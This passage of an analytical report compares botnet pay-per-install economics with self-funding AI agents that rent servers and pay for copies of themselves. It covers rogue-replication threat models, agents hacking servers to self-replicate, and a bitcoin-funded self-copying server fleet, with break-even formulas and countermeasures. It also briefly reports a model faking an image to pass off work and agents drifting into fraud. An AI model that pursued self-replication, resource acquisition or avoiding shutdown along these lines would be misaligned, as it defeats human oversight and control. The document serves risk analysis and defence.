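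Shang (2012), in *Optimal Attack Strategies in a Dynamic Botnet Defense Model*, worked out the best strategy for a rational operator whose botnet could not survive by contagion alone. In the model, his operating costs fall as the botnet grows, but by less and less, while more aggressive attacks raise his risk of getting caught. His best strategy is to attack at full strength until the infected share reaches a certain level, then make just enough effort to hold it there. If the share rises above that level, he stops attacking until it falls back.

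This corrects the assumption that *s* is constant. An operator who followed Shang's strategy would reinvest heavily while his botnet was small and later cut his spending until the replacement ratio was 1. A botnet that has stopped growing may therefore be very profitable. Shang did not test this theoretical model on a real operator's spending.

The Cutwail spam botnet provides some evidence of what botnet operators spend. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied the business from its operators' side in *The Underground Economy of Spam*. Dark Reading reports their estimate that the operators had made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million since June 2009. According to an extract in flyingpenguin's *The Underground Spam Economy*, the botnet had an average of 121,336 internet addresses online each day. The extract also estimates that the operators may have paid $1,500 to $15,000 "on a recurring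 basis" to grow and maintain the botnet, if they didn't have their own system for infecting machines.

That payment works out to 1.2 to 12 cents per address, which is close to the install prices of the time. It looks like the cost of replacing the whole botnet once. If the earnings cover the 15 months to August 2010, each address brought in about 3 to 8 cents a day. Replacing every machine monthly would then have cost about 0.5% to 13% of the income.

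These figures are rough, since addresses don't correspond exactly to machines and the extract doesn't show how often the payment recurred. But they suggest that Cutwail's operators could have afforded many more installs than they needed to keep the botnet the same size. Perhaps they wanted to avoid attention, had as many machines as their spam customers could use, or preferred to keep the profits.

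None of these published models limits the operator's next purchase to what his existing machines have earned. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan come closest, because they subtract the cost of infecting machines from the operator's income. But he can choose any level of effort that he expects to pay off, as though he could always borrow the money. Computer owners in their model can also buy protection when the expected losses justify the fee, so a growing botnet could give them a reason to raise *d*.

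## Is this a good model for AI agents that pay for their own copies?

In a bought botnet, a person collects the income and decides whether to spend it on more machines. A self-funding AI agent would do both without a person, earning enough to cover its running costs and using what is left to pay for copies of itself.

The idea dates back at least to *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which describes an AI system that can make money, buy computing power with it and install itself on the new machines. The money might come from freelance work or cybercrime. The system wouldn't have to escape from its developer, because someone could leak or steal the model first.

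In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described a similar threat called "rogue replication", in which AI systems could acquire the resources they need to run without humans, keep them, and avoid shutdown. In late 2025 METR still considered this one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, alongside AI that greatly speeds up AI research. But it thought OpenAI's agents were very unlikely to manage it before about April 2026 if progress continued at its usual pace. A rogue agent would have to evade police and fraud investigators, and agents did worse in messy real settings than on tests. For example, some could solve hour-long programming problems but still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

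That forecast covered only six months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at a different case, in which agents inside an AI company start running without permission. It concluded that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small operations of this kind but could not have made them very hard to stop. Such agents might run on the company's own computers and so wouldn't have to earn anything.

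AI agents can also spread as worms do, by hacking into other machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into deliberately weak test servers and run copies of an AI model there. One chain of copies reached three more machines in under three hours. Spreading this way takes no money, but it requires vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors, which the researchers think would be hard to find outside a laboratory.

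AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then dropped it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up the release of a model.

### Two conditions for growth

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how an ordinary AI tool could become independent in stages. At first, a human sponsor pays for everything and can stop the agent by closing an account. The agent then starts to cover its own costs but still runs in one place, so the hosting company can shut it down however much money the agent has. Next, it rents machines elsewhere and copies itself onto them. Finally, it learns to change its methods when customers or platforms change theirs. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no agent has got this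 far, but they consider it a near-term possibility.

To fund itself, an AI agent must expect to earn at least as much as it spends on running its model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. To persist, it must create working copies faster than anyone shuts them down.

An agent that pays for its copies can make them only as fast as it saves, so the second condition depends on the first. Suppose that each agent earns *R* dollars a day, spends *C* on running costs and needs *K* to start a copy. If it survives for *T* days on average, the number of copies it can pay for in its lifetime is

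(*R* − *C*)*T*/*K*.

The population grows if this ratio is above 1. The ratio is the same as the replacement ratio of a botnet whose operator reinvests everything, but it shows the running costs explicitly.

An example shows how much the margin matters. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, a graphics processor that can run the smaller models they tested, at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, an agent that rents one continuously pays $36 a day. Suppose it has no other costs, keeps a month's rent ($1,080) in reserve, and must give each copy the same reserve.

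| Earnings per day | Surplus per day | Time to save for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| $36 | $0 | Never |
| $40 | $4 | 270 days |
| $50 | $14 | 77 days |
| $72 | $36 | 30 days |

Agents that each earn $50 a day are comfortably profitable, but their population will still shrink if hosting companies shut them down after 60 days on average, because most will lose their servers before they can afford a copy.

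Qu and colleagues mention botnets only in passing, as one of several technologies that seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. Neither their paper nor the other works discussed here compare self-funding agents with the pay-per-install market. The comparison is therefore this report's own, and no research directly supports it.

### A fleet that rented its own servers

The closest experiment used no AI model at all. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, wrote a program that runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds its own bitcoin wallet. A person sets up the first server. After that, each server, or node, checks its finances every twelve hours and follows fixed rules:

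- If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its remaining bitcoin to the richest other node and lets the lease run out.
- If the lease has less than 30 days left, it pays for more time.
- If it has enough money to spare, it rents another server, installs the program there and gives the new node part of its savings.

The researchers ran the real program against a private bitcoin network and a replica of a marketplace that rents out servers for bitcoin. The "servers" were separate compartments on a single workstation, and a simulated day lasted about 22 seconds. Renting a node cost €98 for 30 days, or about €3.27 a day.

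In one test, the first node started with €10,000 and the fleet had no income. The fleet grew to 33 nodes within 25 days and stayed near that size until the first node expired on day 49. The last node expired on day 153. Copying spread the money across more servers without adding to it. The €10,000 paid for 3,061 days of server time, so a single node that never copied itself could have run for more than eight years.

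The rules also show how much a node had to save. Suppose that it could afford *m* days of rent, including 30 days already paid for. It would buy 30 days for the new node and hand over 40% of the remaining bitcoin, which left it with

0.6*m* − 6

days. At the default setting, it had to keep at least 90 days, so it could copy itself only if *m* was at least 160. That is about €520.

In the other test, the nodes received simulated income. Over 510 days, the fleet mostly had between 40 and 80 live nodes, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The median lifespan was 60 days, but a minority of nodes received a lot of money early, kept most of it when they made copies, and went on to make more copies. The fleet could therefore survive the loss of most of its members.

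The researchers set this income generously, at up to ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half the payments. They also stopped all income whenever the fleet reached 60 nodes, because the workstation couldn't run many more than that, and restarted it when the fleet fell below 40. The test ended when the workstation crashed.

The tests show that the mechanisms for paying, copying and replacing work in the simulated market when money is plentiful. They don't establish Dogariu and Pouwelse's conclusion that such a fleet can sustain itself and grow when its income covers the rent, because no test used an income near the break-even point. A node that only just covers its rent can't save the €520 it needs to make a copy.

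### Did the reckless nodes win?

Each node also had a "caution" setting, which determined how much money it kept in reserve after making a copy. New nodes inherited this setting with a small random change, so the fleet could evolve.

Dogariu and Pouwelse expected less cautious nodes to multiply faster when there was income and cautious nodes to survive better when there wasn't. Only the first prediction held. With income, less cautious nodes made about 50% more copies per day than cautious ones. Without it, cautious nodes died slightly more often, at a rate of 0.0088 per day compared with 0.0066 for less cautious nodes. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured the less cautious lineages.

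The population figures are less clear. By day 450, the most cautious third of the range accounted for about 43% of live nodes and the least cautious third for about 40%. The middle third had shrunk from 43% at day 90 to 16%. Average caution was also higher in the eighth generation than in the first node. If bold nodes had a lasting advantage, they would probably have taken over more of the fleet. This was a single run with short pauses, and longer periods without income might have produced a different result.

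A botnet's operator can choose to stop expanding it, as Cutwail's operators may have done, but a fleet of AI agents with no owner has nobody to make that choice. Because each copy inherits its settings, agents that copy themselves faster will become more common if faster copying is profitable, whatever the first owner wanted.

### What could an agent earn?

Qu and colleagues took their evidence about earnings from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent had succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

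That figure is well out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, while Import AI (2026), a newsletter that covered the results in July, gives 16.1%. The July results don't cover later models.

According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $583 each. If clients paid this average for accepted work and nothing for the rest, an agent's expected income per attempt would be its success rate times $583. The Center for AI Safety also limited how much each agent could spend on a project, which allows a rough comparison of income with costs.

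| Model | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $49 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $36 | $50 |

None of the three would break even if it spent up to the limit on every project, but most projects finished below their limits. Fable 5 would make money if it spent less than $92 per project on average.

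An agent could do better than these averages by specialising in the kinds of project it does well. It wouldn't have to avoid big projects, because success rates on the index don't fall as projects take humans longer. But it would have to find clients, and few would return to a freelancer whose work is usually unacceptable. Brand and Burnham (2026) also point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI can do a whole job.

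The agent would also struggle to tell which of its work is good enough to send. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the index accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a building model it hadn't properly made. An agent that relied on a judge like this would send clients a lot of bad work.

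Agents can also earn money in ways other than freelancing. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, near the low end of hourly prices for renting an A100. They also say that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically novelty cryptocurrencies, so one change in a platform's rules could leave them with no income.

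### Where the comparison holds

Unlike a worm's growth, the fleet's growth in the server experiment depended on money, as ZeroAccess's seems to have. Each time the researchers stopped the income, the fleet shrank from about 70 or 80 nodes to about 40, and it grew again when the income resumed.

A population that pays for copies also depends on whoever sells them. All the nodes in the experiment rented from one marketplace. If that marketplace raised its prices or went offline, every node would be affected at once, and the program had no way to switch to a competitor. An agent that uses a commercial AI model also depends on the model's developer, who can cut off its access. Renting more servers wouldn't help, because the copies on them are useless without the model.

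Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread its copies across several companies and countries, so central control could make such agents rarer but not prevent them. The history of pay-per-install partly supports this, since buyers used several suppliers and services that closed often returned under new names. But an agent would have to find new suppliers and adapt to them by itself, whereas a botnet's operator could do this by messaging someone he knew.

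Payments are another weak point in both cases. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the currency's own rules, which makes it attractive for an agent. But the agent also needs customers who will pay in cryptocurrency and suppliers who will accept it, and it can't open an ordinary bank account because it has no legal identity. InstallBank's affiliates were people and could collect most of their earnings through Payoneer. Blocking payments might therefore work better against agents than against affiliates, at least until more businesses accept payments from software.

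Both kinds of population can buy replacements for members they lose. In the experiment, any node with enough money could replace one that disappeared. Dying nodes also passed on their savings, so losing a server did not necessarily mean losing the money it had earned.

This arrangement has a weakness that ordinary botnets don't share. Dogariu and Pouwelse point out that failing nodes send their money to the richest node they have a record of, so an attacker who took over that node could collect the savings of every nearby node that failed. Tracing the money could therefore be more useful to defenders than shutting down servers one at a time.

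### An install is paid for once

The comparison is weakest on running costs. A buyer of installs pays once, and the owner of the infected computer pays for its electricity, repairs and internet connection. A self-funding agent has to keep paying rent for its hardware. Renting an A100 GPU for each of 10,000 agents would cost between $240,000 and $480,000 a day, whereas 10,000 installs from ruzki's worldwide mix cost a one-time $700. The difference would still be very large if several agents shared one GPU.

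An agent must therefore earn much more than an infected machine to survive. Under the earlier assumptions, a machine from ruzki's mix had to earn only half a cent a day to pay for its replacement. The cheapest A100 costs about $24 a day, almost 5,000 times as much, and the agent must also save for a copy.

Rent also makes interruptions in income more dangerous. ZeroAccess still had infected machines after months without click fraud, but a population of agents would need large reserves to last that long. The experimental fleet began with enough money to run one server for eight years, spent much of it on copies, and was gone within about five months.

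Qu and colleagues argue that agents needn't be profitable all the time, since they could work in narrow fields or operate intermittently. That would be reasonable for an agent that could shut down cheaply and restart when work appeared. But something would have to stay online to detect new work and rent the hardware. A cheap server might be enough, as long as the agent could afford more expensive computing when it needed it.

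The cost depends partly on which model the agent uses. Air and colleagues needed two H100s, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, to run the largest model they could copy in full. Their smaller models fit on one A100, and the researchers think powerful consumer graphics cards could run them. An agent can pay to use a better model over the internet, but then it can copy only its instructions and records, and it still needs the provider's permission to use the model.

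Most home computers that pay-per-install services sell access to couldn't run a model capable of earning enough to cover its costs. If such models become small enough to run on these computers, agents will differ less from botnets, because an agent wouldn't have to pay rent for a copy on an infected computer. The agent, or someone working with it, would then be an ordinary buyer in the criminal market.

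One advantage of renting is that a customer normally has sole use of the server for as long as he pays, and can check its memory and speed. A self-funding agent would therefore avoid much of the "lemons" problem that buyers of installs face, as well as the risk that other malware on the machine exposes it.

### Sellers who can ask for identification

A pay-per-install service can't ask the police for help with a suspicious customer, and governments can only try to shut the service down. A legal hosting company can demand identification, report unusual orders and close accounts, and governments can require it to do so.

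Qu and colleagues suggest measures of this kind, including watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, making fully automated participation more costly, and checking in sensitive cases that a customer is human. These measures could catch an agent before it had many copies. They would need to cover the companies that sell access to AI models as well as those that rent out servers.

Shell companies can get around identity checks, as they did in the legal bundling trade. An agent would need a person to set one up, but Qu and colleagues point out that websites already let agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Some hosts might also prefer not to ask many questions. The checks would still raise the agent's costs, and an agent with a thin profit margin could afford only a small increase.

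### Would there be anyone to arrest?

Caballero and colleagues advise arresting the people behind pay-per-install services, but that advice might be impossible to follow with a self-funding agent. Its developer could have lost interest, died or concealed his identity, and a threat of arrest wouldn't deter the copies.

Early agents would probably have a developer who shares in their earnings, though. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle the money. Each copy could keep its earnings in a separate wallet, all copies could share one wallet with the developer, or each could keep its own wallet and send part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the last two to appear first, because developers want to be paid. A developer who collects money can attract an investigation, and whoever controls a shared wallet can stop the copies from spending.

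The experimental fleet had a similar weak point. Every node checked one online code repository each minute and installed any changes it found without verifying who had made them, so whoever controlled the repository controlled the whole fleet. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to have users vote on changes instead. That would make the fleet harder to seize, but also harder for its creators to correct if something went wrong.

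Qu and colleagues also discuss giving such agents a limited legal identity, so that courts could fine them or freeze their assets. They warn that developers could use this to escape blame, and they would still hold people who enable or profit from an agent liable for harm. If an agent has no known developer, its money may be the only thing a court can reach.

The absence of an operator also helps defenders. If they shut down every copy of a self-funding agent and seize its wallets, nobody is left with savings to pay for a new one. They would have to do both almost completely, since one surviving copy with enough money could start again.

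### Would competition make agents unprofitable?

A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post about agents that pay for themselves, doubts that an independent agent could stay in business, because it would have to compete with agents owned by companies. Those companies get cheaper computing and electricity and already have customers. If an AI model can earn money by itself, any company can use the same model to do the work for less, pushing the price below what the independent agent pays to keep running.

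This is a serious objection, and the server experiment illustrates it. The fleet's storage cost €241 per terabyte per month, against €20 to €25 from commercial providers, because each node rented a whole server at the retail price. Dogariu and Pouwelse accept that the fleet can't compete as ordinary storage, and think its customers would be people whose material other companies won't host.

Copies of an agent would also compete with one another. Ten copies that write the same kind of software may find enough clients, but ten thousand would drive down their own prices. In the formula above, *R* would fall as the population grew. The agents would stop multiplying once their surplus no longer paid for replacements, probably while each still earned slightly more than its rent.

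The objection is weaker for work that legitimate companies refuse to do. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to increase its income might drift into fraud or spam because these pay better, even if its developer never intended it. They say good safety training would make this less likely but might not prevent it over a long period. The forum commenter replies that organised criminals and hostile intelligence agencies would dominate that market too, since they can also run AI models more cheaply than a lone agent.

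The pay-per-install trade gives some reason to doubt that large criminal groups would leave no room for small ones. Novices with small budgets bought installs alongside operators of million-machine botnets. But those novices didn't have to pay for the computers their malware ran on, while a self-funding agent with the same small income would have to rent its own.
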